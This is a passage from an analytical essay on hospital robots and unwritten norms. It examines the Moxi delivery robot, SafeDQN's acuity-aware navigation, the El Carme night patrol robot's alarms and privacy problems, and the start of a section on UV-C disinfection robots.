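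Such resentment could make people notice every mistake and forget the trips that went well. It is less likely to explain details such as the blocked charging spot or the wavering between lifts, and the maker's remark about refining its work with lifts supports the nurses' main point. The hospital's email confirms that staff hardly used the robots. The lift-corner story is plausible, but the only evidence for it is one colleague's retelling, which doesn't show how often such things happened.

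Stephanie Tulk Jesso, an engineering researcher at Binghamton University, looked for nurses' opinions on Reddit. Proof News reports that all 19 users who said they had worked with Moxi felt negatively about it. This is a poor sample, because nurses without complaints have little reason to post about a delivery robot, and it is hard to check that these users had worked with one. But Tulk Jesso, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *The translation and implementation of robotics and embodied AI in healthcare* that opinions of TUG on Reddit tended to be neutral. If Reddit attracted only complaints, opinions of TUG should have been as negative. Moxi itself, or what hospitals promised when they introduced it, seems to have disappointed people more.

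Tulk Jesso and colleagues also state that they know of no peer-reviewed publication with evidence that either robot is useful. This seems too strong for TUG, because Georgadarellis and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which it shortened delivery times for medicines. The claim is more accurate for Moxi. *A systematic review of collaborative robots for nurses* (Babalola, Gaston and colleagues, 2024), an earlier review that Tulk Jesso co-wrote, also found little evidence on how such robots support nursing, so much of this criticism comes from overlapping groups of authors.

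Diligent's totals count completed deliveries but leave out failed ones, calls for help and trips made with an escort. Even a million deliveries therefore don't show how well Moxi behaves around people. The company may well have logs of how often Moxi stopped in a lift or asked a passer-by to press a button, and these would be better evidence than either side's anecdotes.

### A new owner and a faster robot

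Serve Robotics, whose main business is delivery robots on city pavements, agreed to pay $29 million in shares for Diligent, which had raised over $100 million from investors. Serve's chief executive, Kashani, later confirmed the purchase in *Welcoming Diligent Robotics*. Kashani expects the pavement and hospital robots to share navigation software and learn from each other's data. This could make the hospital robots worse at yielding to people. Cheon and Shin found that pedestrians tend to make way for pavement robots, and software trained on many such encounters might come to rely on people moving aside. Serve does acknowledge that hospitals need "an unobtrusive presence", and it may train for the difference.

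In August 2026, Diligent began delivering a new model, Moxi 2.0, to hospitals including the one in Los Angeles. It processes sensor data 10 to 15 times faster, according to the company, and so reacts sooner to crowded corridors and opening lift doors. Thomaz said that the first model "often had to move conservatively" to stay safe, which may explain some of the hesitation that nurses saw. Faster perception should reduce the malfunctions in the table, but it would help the nurse in the corner less, because a robot can detect a passenger instantly without recognizing that she wants to get out.

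Diligent is also considering work outside hospital wards. On 3 December 2026, the medical technology firm BD (2026) announced that it was exploring pharmacy robotics with Diligent. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that Diligent was also planning to enter senior living when it unveiled Moxi 2.0 in October 2025. In senior living, the robot would use corridors that are part of residents' homes, and a resident who found it annoying would meet it again the next day.

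## A navigation system that learns to avoid critical patients in an emergency department

Emergency departments are hard places for delivery robots, as Thomaz acknowledged when she described the Moxi prototype. The corridors are often cluttered, and some of the beds there are occupied. A robot that takes the shortest route may drive through an area where staff are resuscitating a patient. *Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department* (Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2021) presents SafeDQN, a system that learns to avoid critical patients. It estimates each patient's acuity, meaning how severely ill they are and how urgently they need care, and penalises routes that pass high-acuity patients.

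### One interruption every six minutes

People already interrupt emergency staff as often as once every six minutes, according to *Robot, Uninterrupted* (Matsumoto, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023). The figure seems to come from *Emergency department workplace interruptions* (Chisholm, Collison and colleagues, 2000). One investigator followed physicians in three emergency departments for three hours at a time and counted an average of 30.9 interruptions per session, or one every 5.8 minutes. The figure therefore describes doctors, not nurses or porters. Matsumoto and colleagues also cite *SPRINT Through Tasks* (Todd, Traylor and colleagues, 2020), but that paper gives no rate of its own and cites the same study.

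Other counts vary widely, and one interruption every six minutes, or ten an hour, is near the high end. *Physician, Interrupted* (Blocker, Heaton and colleagues, 2017) reports 11.2 interruptions an hour, while *Emergency department physicians' distribution of time in the fast paced-workflow* reports 4.0. Patient Safety Solutions' *Interruptions in the ED* (2018) cites a 2011 study that found medians of 12 interruptions in two hours at academic hospitals and six at community hospitals.

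In the study by Blocker and colleagues, nearly half of the interruptions were other doctors and nurses speaking to the physician face to face. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* (Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and found that some interruptions carried information needed for patients' care. Only one of the studies examined task errors directly, and the evidence did not establish that distractions harm patients, so nobody can say how much harm a passing robot would do. Even so, people who aren't helping a team restart a heart are expected to keep out of its way, and the same norm applies to a robot delivering linen.

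### Estimating acuity from a crowd

SafeDQN relies on two assumptions: critically ill patients have more staff around them, and those staff move faster. The first came partly from emergency staff, whom the researchers had worked with for several years. The system analyses a video of each team and computes an acuity score:

AS = v × P / (1 + T)

P is the largest number of people an object detector finds in the video, v is the average amount of movement, and T is the number of patients under treatment in the department. Taylor and colleagues tried two ways of measuring movement. Optical flow estimates how parts of the picture shift from one frame to the next, and a keypoint detector follows distinctive points.

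Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight people are working on a patient, their movement is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the department has nine patients. The score is 0.5 × 8 / 10 = 0.4. If two people are bandaging a wrist and their movement is 0.1, the score is 0.02.

T is the same for every patient at a given moment, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it lowers every score as the department fills up. With a fixed threshold for "high acuity", the robot would class fewer patients as critical on a busy night. Taylor and colleagues similarly suggest that a department with many critical patients may need a higher threshold so that the robot can still find a route. Raising the threshold is practical, but it gives a patient less protection when others are critically ill too.

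### Learning a route from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent starts in some state, takes an action, receives a number called a reward and arrives in a new state. SafeDQN represents the department as a grid of squares. The state is the robot's position, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. The agent must find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the largest total reward over the trip.

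Q-learning does this by estimating a value Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and the best available actions afterwards. After each move, the agent adjusts its old estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and "max" selects the best action a′ from that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1, reaching the destination earns 1 and every other move earns −0.04. The agent first learns that the final move is worth 1, then that the move before it is worth −0.04 + 1 = 0.96, and the one before that 0.92, so the values spread backwards from the destination across the grid.

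A table could hold these values for a small grid. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which in SafeDQN outputs one value for each of the four moves. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and the target. The agent stores its past moves and trains on random samples of them. It computes the targets with an older copy of the network, which it updates periodically. During training, it makes a random move with probability 0.1 so that it keeps trying new routes.

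The norm enters through the reward function:

| What the robot does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaches its destination | +1 |
| Enters a patient-room area | −0.75 |
| Passes a high-acuity patient | −0.30 |
| Returns to a square it has already visited | −0.25 |
| Passes a low-acuity patient | −0.15 |
| Makes any other move | −0.04 |

The system also receives a penalty for leaving the grid, which the paper prints without the minus sign it presumably needs. The largest penalty in the table is for entering patient-room areas, so the system also protects privacy to some extent, although the paper doesn't describe this as a privacy measure.

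### When the longer route wins

Suppose the robot is at a fork on an invented map, with the paper's rewards and γ = 1. The corridor ahead reaches the destination in five moves, one of which passes a team resuscitating a patient, for a total reward of 3 × (−0.04) − 0.30 + 1 = 0.58. The side corridor takes nine moves and passes nobody, for a total of 8 × (−0.04) + 1 = 0.68. The robot takes the side corridor, whereas a program that minimised distance would send it past the team.

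If the side corridor took 11 moves, the robot would still choose it, for a total reward of 0.60. If it took 13, the reward would be only 0.52, and the robot would drive past the resuscitation instead. A handwritten rule could forbid this, but a reward function only penalizes it. Passing a critical patient reduces the reward by 0.26 more than an ordinary move does, so the robot will detour by about six squares to avoid one. Whether six squares is the right limit is a question for doctors and nurses at least as much as for engineers, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the values.

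The penalty also doesn't depend on what the robot is carrying, so the robot makes the same detour with an emergency drug as with a box of gloves. In *Socially intelligent task and motion planning for human-robot interaction*, Frank and Riek (2020) propose a planner that would take the urgency of the errand into account when deciding whether to break a social norm. They planned to test it in a mock emergency department, including a case where the robot's request for help would interrupt a clinician treating a patient. The paper describes the design and the expected results but doesn't report any actual results.

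Another weakness appears if a patient collapses after the robot has entered a corridor. The penalty for going back two squares is 0.50, compared with 0.30 for driving on past the team. The robot also cannot wait, because none of its four actions is to stand still. A porter would probably stop at a distance or turn round. This problem does not arise in SafeDQN's simulation, where patients stay in place and their number is fixed.

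### Copying people instead

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from routes that people have taken, so designers don't have to choose the rewards themselves, as Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021) explain in *From Learning to Relearning*. This could capture habits that nobody has put into words. Hurtado and colleagues warn that it can also copy prejudice, and that data without people who have difficulty walking may leave a robot unable to predict their movements. A designer's assumptions can also introduce bias. Hurtado and colleagues discuss one navigation model that took gender as an input and never allowed the robot to interact with women at close range.

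When a patient's heart stops in an emergency department, nurses and doctors run towards the bed. A robot trained to copy their routes could learn to approach the patients it should avoid, unless the data also showed who had a reason to be there. Porters' routes would be better examples, but it would be hard to tell from them whether a porter was avoiding a resuscitation or just preferred another corridor.

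### The test on television footage

Taylor and colleagues found no video dataset from real emergency departments, so they collected footage from YouTube. Their search terms included "gunshot wound trauma" and the titles of documentary and reality series such as *Boston Med* and *Untold Stories of the E.R.* They removed scenes without patient treatment and cut the rest into 689 short clips. They labeled the clips by the number of people the detector found, which gave 139 high-acuity clips and 550 low-acuity clips.

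The researchers placed five clips of each kind at random positions on four simulated maps. When the agent moved to a square, it received the clip placed there. They compared SafeDQN with a random walk and with A* and Dijkstra's algorithm, two standard methods for finding short paths, over 100 runs. The table gives the average number of high-acuity penalties per run, first with optical flow and then with keypoints.

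| Map | Random walk | A* | Dijkstra | SafeDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 / 5.6 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0 / 0.1 |
| 2 | 3.1 / 10.9 | 0 / 0 | 0.1 / 0 | 0.1 / 0 |
| 3 | 6.7 / 2.1 | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 | 4.7 / 10.4 | 0.1 / 1.0 | 0.1 / 1.5 | 0 / 0.3 |

SafeDQN incurred significantly fewer of these penalties than the other methods, but the random walk is a very weak baseline because it took more than 200 steps per trip. The difference between SafeDQN and either A* or Dijkstra was tiny except on the fourth map with keypoints. On most of these maps, the short routes rarely passed a critical patient, so SafeDQN had little to improve.

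SafeDQN's average route was shorter than Dijkstra's in seven of the eight comparisons, which Taylor and colleagues count as a success. This is puzzling because Dijkstra's algorithm always finds a shortest path, so no other method can find a shorter one between the same two points on the same map. The runs may have had different start or end points, or the programs may have treated some squares differently.

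Dijkstra's algorithm with the same penalties built into its map would have been a fairer comparison. If the penalties are known and nobody moves, it is guaranteed to find the best route without training. Taylor and colleagues chose a method that learns by exploring because emergency departments change often and are hard to model. That is a reasonable motive, but their simulated department didn't change during a trip, and a real robot can't learn by disrupting thousands of resuscitations. The paper's more useful idea is probably the acuity score, which an ordinary planner could also use.

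### Calm teams and lively crowds

The score measures activity around a patient, which is only a proxy for acuity. A dying man whose family has asked for no further treatment might have a nurse and his daughter sitting by his bed, almost motionless. With two people, movement of 0.05 and nine patients in the department, his score is 0.01, lower than that of the patient with the bandaged wrist. SafeDQN would treat his bed as a good place to drive past, though most people would lower their voices there. A patient being quietly examined by a doctor for a stroke could get a similar score.

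At a shift change, ten people may gather at a desk, laughing and putting on coats. If their movement is 0.4, their score is also 0.4, the same as the resuscitation team's in the earlier example. The robot then makes an unnecessary detour, which is less harmful than intruding on a critical patient. A hospital could accept many such detours to avoid one intrusion, but lowering the threshold would protect the dying man only if it were so low that almost everybody counted as critical.

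The test could not reveal either mistake because the labels came from the number of people in the picture, which is also part of the score, rather than from a clinician's judgement of the patient. The results therefore show that SafeDQN can avoid crowded clips. Television probably makes the proxy look better than it is, because editors favour dramatic emergencies over quiet ones. Optical flow also picks up the movement of a handheld camera, and a moving robot's camera would cause the same problem.

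Hospitals already have better information about acuity, since staff assess how urgent each case is when the patient arrives. A robot could combine that record with what its camera detects, although the record may be out of date if a patient suddenly gets worse. Using the record might also reduce the need for video. SafeDQN has to film patients at their most exposed to keep away from them, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that privacy concerns, blocked views and noisy images could make cameras hard to use in a real department.

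### Twelve doctors at the controls

Whether an interruption is acceptable also depends on more than how sick the patient is. Matsumoto and colleagues asked 12 emergency physicians to simulate an ultrasound scan with a remotely operated robot. The physicians clicked through recorded footage of the robot and patient from a simulation centre as though they were driving the robot, and researchers interrupted each of them three times.

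Eleven of the 12 doctors broke off to deal with a patient whose blood pressure had suddenly dropped, and only three did so to discharge a stable patient. But all 12 took a call from an orthopaedic consultant about a broken leg, because the consultant would then be unavailable for two hours. The patient was not critically ill, but missing the call would have delayed treatment. The doctors were also less willing to stop if they were sterile, were in the middle of a procedure, or had already left the same patient once. The acuity score doesn't include any of these factors or the consultant's availability.

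The doctors disagreed about what the robot should do in their absence. When they were interrupted while interviewing the patient, eight of the nine who left wanted the robot to continue with standard questions. One participant didn't want it to answer patients' questions, while another was comfortable with it helping to care for someone having a heart attack. Even fetching a bag could be difficult, because an aggressive patient's bag may contain a weapon, but refusing to fetch it means withholding the patient's property. All the participants were physicians, so nurses and patients might well have set different limits.

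### A planner for people who move

Unlike SafeDQN, whose simulated patients and teams stay in their squares, CoHAN (Co-operative Human-Aware Navigation) handles people who walk about. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (Sorokoletova and Iocchi, 2024) adapts it for MARRtina, a bedside robot intended for a hospital in Rome. The planner adds a penalty for coming too close to people who are standing still or appearing from behind them. It plans the likely paths of the two nearest moving people together with the robot's own, to work out who should move aside. If a person blocks the way, the robot is supposed to back off and let them through.

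In simulation, a robot using CoHAN met a person coming towards it in a corridor lined with stretchers and reversed all the way out, although it had planned for the person to step into a gap between the stretchers. In a narrow corridor, it always collided with a simulated person who kept walking. Sorokoletova and Iocchi call this the human's fault and give the example of someone looking at a phone. In a hospital, the person could also be pushing a heavy bed and unable to stop in time. The robot also drove between two people who were facing each other, though they were more than three metres apart.

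The hardest test simulated a heart attack in an intensive care unit, with staff running to the bedside across the robot's path. CoHAN avoided everyone in five of its ten runs. In the other five, it could find no safe spot and stopped, and people ran into it. The robot's previous planner failed every time. Part of the problem is that CoHAN tracks only two moving people, and an emergency brings many more. It also doesn't estimate how ill a patient is, so it reacts only to the running staff.

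Forty physicians watched videos of the simulations and gave the robot's behaviour an average acceptability of about 82 per cent. The ratings were almost the same for crowded and uncrowded scenes, and nobody gave any video fewer than three points out of five, even one in which the robot stopped in the middle of the emergency. The ratings may be high because a video of a simulation doesn't convey what it is like to find a robot in the way. This seems a more likely explanation than doctors being very tolerant.

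### Work since 2021

Taylor and colleagues planned to put SafeDQN on a physical robot that would bring supplies to medical students during training sessions, but no results from that test appear to have been published. Taylor's later work moved the robot to the bedside, where it is part of the team and needs to follow different norms from a robot that is passing through. *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025) compares speech with blinking lights as ways for a robotic crash cart, which holds emergency supplies, to help a team find an item with as little disruption to care as possible.

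*Think When It Matters* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a standard approach to moving among people that needs a lot of data to capture the nuances of social behaviour. It adds a model that interprets images and language, which the robot uses only when the situation requires it. *CSIR* (2026) addresses deliveries to people whose location the robot doesn't know, with 1,500 simulated scenarios and trials on a real robot. A robot searching for a particular nurse may find her at the bedside of a critical patient, so it would need something like an acuity score to decide whether to approach.

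As of late 2026, no published study seems to report an acuity-aware navigation system running in a working emergency department.

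## A patrol robot that enters patients' rooms at night

*An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (Gebellí and Ros, 2025) describes a robot that toured the orthogeriatric ward of El Carme, entering patients' rooms to look for people who had fallen. The delivery robots in the earlier cases mostly kept to corridors and lifts, and SafeDQN's largest penalty was for entering patient-room areas. El Carme is a publicly owned intermediate care centre in Badalona, near Barcelona. Most patients there are elderly people with orthopaedic conditions and several other illnesses, and they stay for weeks or months. The robot was a TIAGo, a wheeled machine with a movable head, made by PAL Robotics. Gebellí works for PAL Robotics, and Ros works at the Spanish research institute IIIA-CSIC.

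A night patrol could help because three or four nurses and assistants work on the ward at night, compared with seven or eight in the morning, so a patient who falls at night may lie on the floor for longer. Pharaon, a European project that helped to fund the work, cited medical staff in its announcement *SAFE-LY* who said that a delayed response substantially hinders older patients' recovery. The project promised that the robot would bring help much faster in critical situations.

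### Design with the staff and without the patients

The International Federation of Robotics' *SANDRo Trial* (2024) describes an earlier project at El Carme in which TIAGo made rounds of the rooms and notified the nursing station if a closed door kept it out. For the new project, researchers spent eight months designing the robot's task and behaviour with the staff. According to PAL Robotics' *SAFE-LY Project*, they began with a week on the ward in January 2024, steering the robot by remote control while they followed nurses around and tried out possible jobs for it.

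Some ideas that had sounded good in meetings failed during the week. Staff had wanted the robot to deliver things, but most patients could not reach the items it brought. Gebellí, Ros and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Explainable Robots*, also report that nurses took longer to enter a destination and wait for the robot than to carry the item themselves. The team, the ward's managers and its staff agreed that the robot would only patrol.

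The researchers then listed situations in which the robot might confuse people, such as a fall alarm for a patient who is sitting in a chair. They scored each one from 0 to 5 on how often it was likely to happen and how serious the confusion would be, and used the average of the two scores to decide what to test first. The list had 37 entries, all written from the nursing staff's point of view. *Co-designing Explainable Robots* acknowledges that such a list should include patients too, but concentrates on the main users. Gebellí and Ros write that patients were "not explicitly included" in the design process, although they met the robot and were generally curious about it.

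If patients had helped write the El Carme list, it would probably have included waking up to find a machine at the foot of the bed. Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, asked 16 German nurses and eight patients and relatives about a planned robot that would help turn people in bed. One nurse thought a device suddenly appearing at the bedside could frighten a patient, and participants were especially worried about this for people with cognitive illnesses. Some also wondered whether the robot would photograph intimate areas or record private conversations. None of the participants had lived with the robot, and its job was different from the patrol robot's, but the El Carme list had no obvious place for their fears.

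The remote-control trials ran from nine in the morning to midnight, so they missed most of the hours when patients are asleep. This may be why nobody noticed that the screen was too bright at night until the robot was in regular use.

### How a patrol worked

Staff used a phone app to schedule rounds, choosing a start time, an end time and the rooms to visit. When a round began, the robot left its charger and drove to a point in front of the first door, then to a point just inside, and then to one or more "scanning points" in the room. At each scanning point it stopped and turned its head to look around. It searched for people only at these points, because searching while driving would have caused more false alarms.

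The robot had a thermal camera, which works in the dark, and a colour camera. Software marked keypoints on any person in the picture, mainly at the hips and shoulders, and used depth measurements to calculate their height above the floor. It then used a simple rule to class each person as fallen, standing or in a safe posture.

There were three alarms for possible danger to patients:

- **A person on the floor.** This alarm was always on in the selected rooms, and the robot made no further checks before raising it.
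- **A patient out of bed.** Staff could switch this on for patients at high risk of falling. The alarm went off if the person was alone or if no nurse was nearby, which the robot estimated from the Bluetooth signals of the staff's phones.
- **A closed door.** Staff could also switch this on for vulnerable patients, whom they wanted to keep in view. The robot raised it if it could find no path from the corridor to the point inside the room.

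The phones rang, vibrated and showed details of the incident until somebody pressed a button to take charge of it. In earlier tests, staff had found that a picture helped them judge whether an alarm was serious.

These rules cover postures and paths, so they miss much that a nurse would notice immediately. As described, the second alarm could go off when a daughter is helping her father to the bathroom, because no nurse is with them. The robot could presumably also mistake a trolley parked in a doorway for a closed door.

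### Seven weeks of patrols

Nine nurses and 22 nursing assistants took part in the evaluation. The robot ran autonomously around the clock for five weeks, stopped for three weeks because of a hardware repair and the researchers' holidays, and then ran for two more. It patrolled for 327.8 hours and covered 78.2 kilometres. In 641 rounds it made 7,656 room inspections, or about 12 per round and 156 per day. The published totals combine day and night.

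Staff used the app to report whether each alarm was correct:

| Alarm | Total | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the floor | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Patient out of bed | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Closed door | 68 | 28 | 40 |

The closed-door figures are unreliable because staff on some shifts misunderstood the question at first and reversed their answers. No similar problem was reported for the fall figures. All 14 fall alarms were false, and the robot missed all three actual falls because it was idle or in other rooms.

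The robot was likely to be elsewhere when a patient fell. It patrolled for an average of 6.7 hours a day, in about 13 rounds of half an hour each. It spent roughly two and a half minutes on each room, including the drive there, so even a room visited on every round had the robot in it for about half an hour a day. A patrol can still find someone who fell earlier, but that may take hours if the robot is on its charger. More rounds would shorten the wait but also mean more visits to people who had not fallen.

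It is also unclear whether the robot would have recognised the falls if it had been there. When a staff member lay on the floor to test it, the robot did not react, and the study reports no case of it detecting a fall, real or staged. Staff had asked for a system that caught nearly every fall, and they would accept false alarms if these were easy to dismiss.

The robot needed help far more often than it reported a patient in danger. It got stuck and called for someone to clear its path 225 times, or four to five times a day. Staff also pressed its emergency button 45 times, mostly to push a stranded robot back to its charger, and restarted it 36 times. Each of these problems interrupted someone's work, and at night there were only three or four people to handle them. Their comments suggest that they did not mind much, because anyone on the shift could fix the problems quickly.

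### What the cameras sent

Gebellí and Ros treated privacy as a core requirement. The robot sent images only when it raised an alarm and only to the phones of authorised staff, and the images were not stored. It did not interact by voice, and the system processed no personal or medical information. They concluded that patients were "not directly identifiable".

Much of this is sensible. In Nissenbaum's terms, the pictures went to people who may properly see a patient on the floor, and most patients would accept sending them in a suspected emergency. Deleting the images also limits what an intruder could steal, though a security flaw could still expose a live camera.

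The claim about identification goes too far. An alert gave the room, as it must to be useful, and a nurse on the ward knows who is in it. The claim about medical information is also generous, because switching on the out-of-bed alarm for a room marks its occupant as likely to fall. Nurses need to know this but visitors don't, and the robot's chest screen showed when it was issuing an alert. Staff had also suggested that the robot stand outside the room with its lights flashing. This would help nurses find the right door, but everyone else in the corridor would also learn that something may be wrong with the person inside.

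False alarms weaken the protection, because a picture can be sent whenever the software flags possible danger, even if there is none. The 14 false fall alarms and three false out-of-bed alarms could each have sent staff phones a picture of someone who needed no help. Seventeen is not many in seven weeks, and the recipients could have walked into the room themselves. But a patient might be half dressed in such a picture, and a nurse might open it in a corridor or at another patient's bedside.

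The system also affected staff privacy, because it recorded who dealt with each alarm and how long each person kept the app open. Staff had consented to this for the study. In the German interviews, nurses feared that a boss might use such data to check on them. At El Carme, managers were interested in tracing incidents afterwards, while nursing staff cared more about how well the robot performed. If the hospital adopted the system permanently, someone would probably ask to keep the pictures instead of deleting them, so that they could help settle disputes about how a patient ended up on the floor.

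### Entering without asking

These safeguards protect information but do not limit the robot's access to the room. Leaving out voice interaction even made it harder for the robot to enter politely, because it cannot ask to come in or understand a patient who tells it to go away.

Nurses on a night round, like the robot, do not ask permission at every bed. They come in quietly, and a patient who wakes up usually knows who they are and why they are there. A nurse who finds somebody on a commode can apologise and leave. The robot's published behaviour includes no such response, so it would apparently stop at its scanning point and look around whatever the patient was doing.

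Once the robot was running, staff noticed part of the problem. One said that "it should say hello before entering", another wanted a very basic greeting, and a third said people expected it to talk. The researchers quickly added a sound before each entry and dimmed the screen at night. As Bicchieri's account would suggest, nobody had specified a greeting during eight months of design work, although everyone on the ward presumably greets patients.

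A sound announces the robot without giving the patient a choice, and at night it may wake someone who would have slept through the visit. Gebellí and Ros do not mention a quieter night setting, and they did not measure patients' sleep. The only staff remark they report that relates to sleep is the complaint about the bright screen. They quote no complaints about noise, but this is weak evidence that the robot was quiet. The questionnaires asked staff how often they used the robot and how it could be improved, and patients received no questionnaire.

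The evidence about patients' views comes from the staff. One participant reported that several patients felt accompanied, and that only one did not want the robot in the room. Another said that patients generally liked it and felt "watched over". Some missed it on days when it had not yet come. These remarks deserve some weight, because patients who stay for weeks may be glad of a visitor. But patients who depend on the nurses may be reluctant to complain to them about the robot, and confused patients may be unable to.

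The study does not report whether the patient who objected got their wish, though staff could easily have left the room off the list. The 31 people who gave written consent were all staff, and the hospital's organisation waived ethical approval because it considered this an innovation project rather than research. That may be a correct reading of the rules, but it removed the step at which someone would normally have asked patients for their consent.

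### The closed door

A closed door on a ward is a hard case because the patient may want privacy or need help. She may have shut it to use a commode, to cry or to talk to her husband, or a nurse may be washing her. A confused patient may also have closed the door, got up and fallen where nobody could see him. The unwritten norm is to knock before opening a closed door, but people also expect somebody to check on a patient who might fall.

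The El Carme robot handled part of this well. It did not try to open the door, and it left the decision to a person. Staff could switch the alarm on only for the patients they were worried about. For everyone else, a closed door kept the robot out, so a patient who could walk to the door could refuse the visit by closing it.

The vulnerable patients had no such protection. Those who could not leave their beds could not close the door, and staff kept it open to see in. If someone did close it, the robot called a nurse. The patients with the strongest reason to be watched therefore had the fewest ways to get time alone. The software's only rule about closed doors treated them as a sign of danger, so of the four kinds of failure, this is the one where nobody specified the norm.

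Closed doors produced 68 of the 87 alarms about patients. An alarm presumably counted as "correct" if the door really was closed, whether or not the patient was in trouble. Gebellí and Ros do not report what staff found behind the doors in the 28 alarms confirmed as correct. If most of those patients were being washed by a nurse, the closed-door rule was mainly a nuisance, but even one patient in difficulty would make it look much better.

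A nurse can find out in seconds whether a patient behind a closed door is all right by knocking, listening and asking. The robot could not do this, but it already estimated where staff phones were and could have stayed silent when one seemed to be inside the room. Its door rule apparently did not use this information. Bluetooth distances are rough, so a phone in the corridor might sometimes suppress an alarm that mattered. The robot could instead raise the alarm only if the door was still closed on its next round. With continuous patrols, this would give a patient about half an hour of privacy, but it could also leave someone on the floor for that long. How long is acceptable depends on the patient, and many patients could say if someone asked them during the day.

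### When the palliative patients arrived

In the middle of the third week, the centre began moving patients and staff from its palliative unit, which had closed for the summer, onto the robot's ward. Use of the robot then dropped noticeably, and staff rated their own use significantly lower in the fourth week than in the first. Use recovered after the palliative patients left and the three-week break ended.

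Patrols did not increase, even though the new patients were more seriously ill. Staff explained that more relatives and colleagues were now in the rooms, so the robot was less useful. It also moved badly among visitors and was mostly idle when families were around. The newcomers had less experience with it and were more sceptical about its role in palliative care. One of the robot's keenest early users said there was "a lot of fuss".

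Gebellí and Ros compare this with the differences between wards that Mutlu and Forlizzi found in 2008. The similarity is real, but the staff at El Carme could choose which rooms the robot visited and when, so they could keep it away from a family at a deathbed without a written rule. They may not have been thinking of dignity, though. Gebellí and Ros do not explain what the new staff were sceptical about, and crowded rooms and unfamiliar software would be enough to explain the drop.

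### Whether the intrusion was worth it

On the published results, the robot's safety benefit does not justify 7,656 visits to patients' rooms. The clearest benefit was two correct reports of a patient out of bed, either of which may have prevented a fall. Some of the closed-door alarms may also have been useful. The drawbacks were three missed falls, more than 200 calls for help and an unknown number of disturbed nights. The project had promised faster responses, but the evaluation did not measure response times or compare the results with a period or ward without the robot. Even with such a comparison, three falls would be too few to show a difference.

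The strongest argument for the night patrols is that the robot was a prototype, and researchers cannot improve a fall detector without trying it where people fall. But this supports a trial with patients who have agreed to it more strongly than it supports entering the rooms of people who were never formally asked.

Both staff and patients spoke of peace of mind, which is a benefit of a sort. Gebellí and Ros call this a possible placebo effect, because it did not depend on the robot detecting anything. It could do harm if night nurses checked a room less often because they believed the robot was watching it. Nobody reported this happening, but one enthusiastic user said, "We cannot be there all night, but the robot can", although the robot spent only a couple of minutes in each room. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, studied the staff over the first five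 weeks. Where staff lacked information about the robot, they became more confident that they understood it but did not understand it any better.

Gebellí and Ros are more favourable. They acknowledge that the alarms performed poorly, but judge the system good enough for its intended tasks because usability ratings and use did not decline significantly over the deployment as a whole. However, usability ratings did fall significantly in the first two weeks, and with an average of 13.5 people answering each weekly questionnaire, the test could easily have missed a moderate lasting decline. Continued use is also a poor measure of safety when management supports the project. One participant said, "I am using it because we have to." Gebellí and Ros never directly weigh the gain in safety against the intrusion on patients, and they leave privacy and ethics for further consideration if the prototype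 becomes a product.

For a finished version, Gebellí and Ros recommend a more precise depth camera or a three-dimensional laser scanner, and better ways of getting around obstacles. These changes might well reduce the false alarms and the calls for help, but they would help less with falls that happen while the robot is in another room. A fixed sensor over the bed would cover those falls, but it would be in the room all the time, and some patients might prefer a robot that checks on them and leaves.

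## Ultraviolet disinfection robots and the rule that the room must be empty

Unlike the El Carme robot, which entered rooms because patients were in them, a robot that disinfects with ultraviolet-C light (UV-C) may work only in empty rooms, since the light burns skin and eyes. This rule is written down, unlike most of the norms in the earlier cases, and it has no exceptions. SafeDQN would drive past a critical patient if the detour was long enough, but a disinfection robot must never switch on its lamps beside a person, however urgent the task. Staff still have to work out who has to leave, who has to wait for the bed and what to do when somebody needs to get in.

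### How the light kills microbes and injures people

UV-C is ultraviolet light with wavelengths between 200 and 280 nanometres. Microbes' genetic material absorbs this light strongly, according to the US regulator of medical devices (FDA, 2025). The light causes abnormal bonds within a strand of DNA, which distort it so that the microbe can no longer reproduce. Inactivating spores takes a much higher dose than inactivating ordinary bacteria.

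The dose is the light's intensity multiplied by the exposure time, and the intensity falls with the square of the distance. A surface two metres from the lamp therefore needs four times as long as one at one metre. The light doesn't reach surfaces in shadow or penetrate dirt, so somebody still has to clean by hand. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of ultraviolet–C robots in isolation room disinfection*, measured the dose on 270 surfaces in a Taiwanese isolation ward after five minutes of light from each side of the bed, and found that 51 had received none.

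Ultraviolet light can burn people's skin and the surface of their eyes. The FDA also lists cataracts and delayed cancers as possible harms, and notes that some medicines increase the risk. Someone who walks in on a disinfection robot may feel nothing at the time. Symptoms of the eye injury typically take 6 to 12 hours to appear, according to *Changing Incidence and Characteristics of Photokeratoconjunctivitis During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. *Corneal Subbasal Nerve Recovery in an Acute Case of Ultraviolet Keratitis* describes a woman who spent 5 to 10 minutes near a UV-C lamp that was still on in a laboratory hood. Severe pain and blurred vision began about five hours later.

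### Self-driving robots and lamps on wheels

Manufacturers and researchers use the word "robot" both for machines that drive themselves around the room with their lamps on and for lamps on wheels that staff push into place, switch on and later move to the next position. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for LightStrike+* calls the LightStrike+ a robot, although it has a handle for pushing and pulling. The Taiwanese study also used the word for a machine that stood still during each five-minute cycle.

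Ultraviolet robots need an empty room whether or not they drive themselves, so evidence about delayed beds applies to both kinds. There is much less evidence about navigation, and it applies only to the self-driving kind.

### Keeping people out

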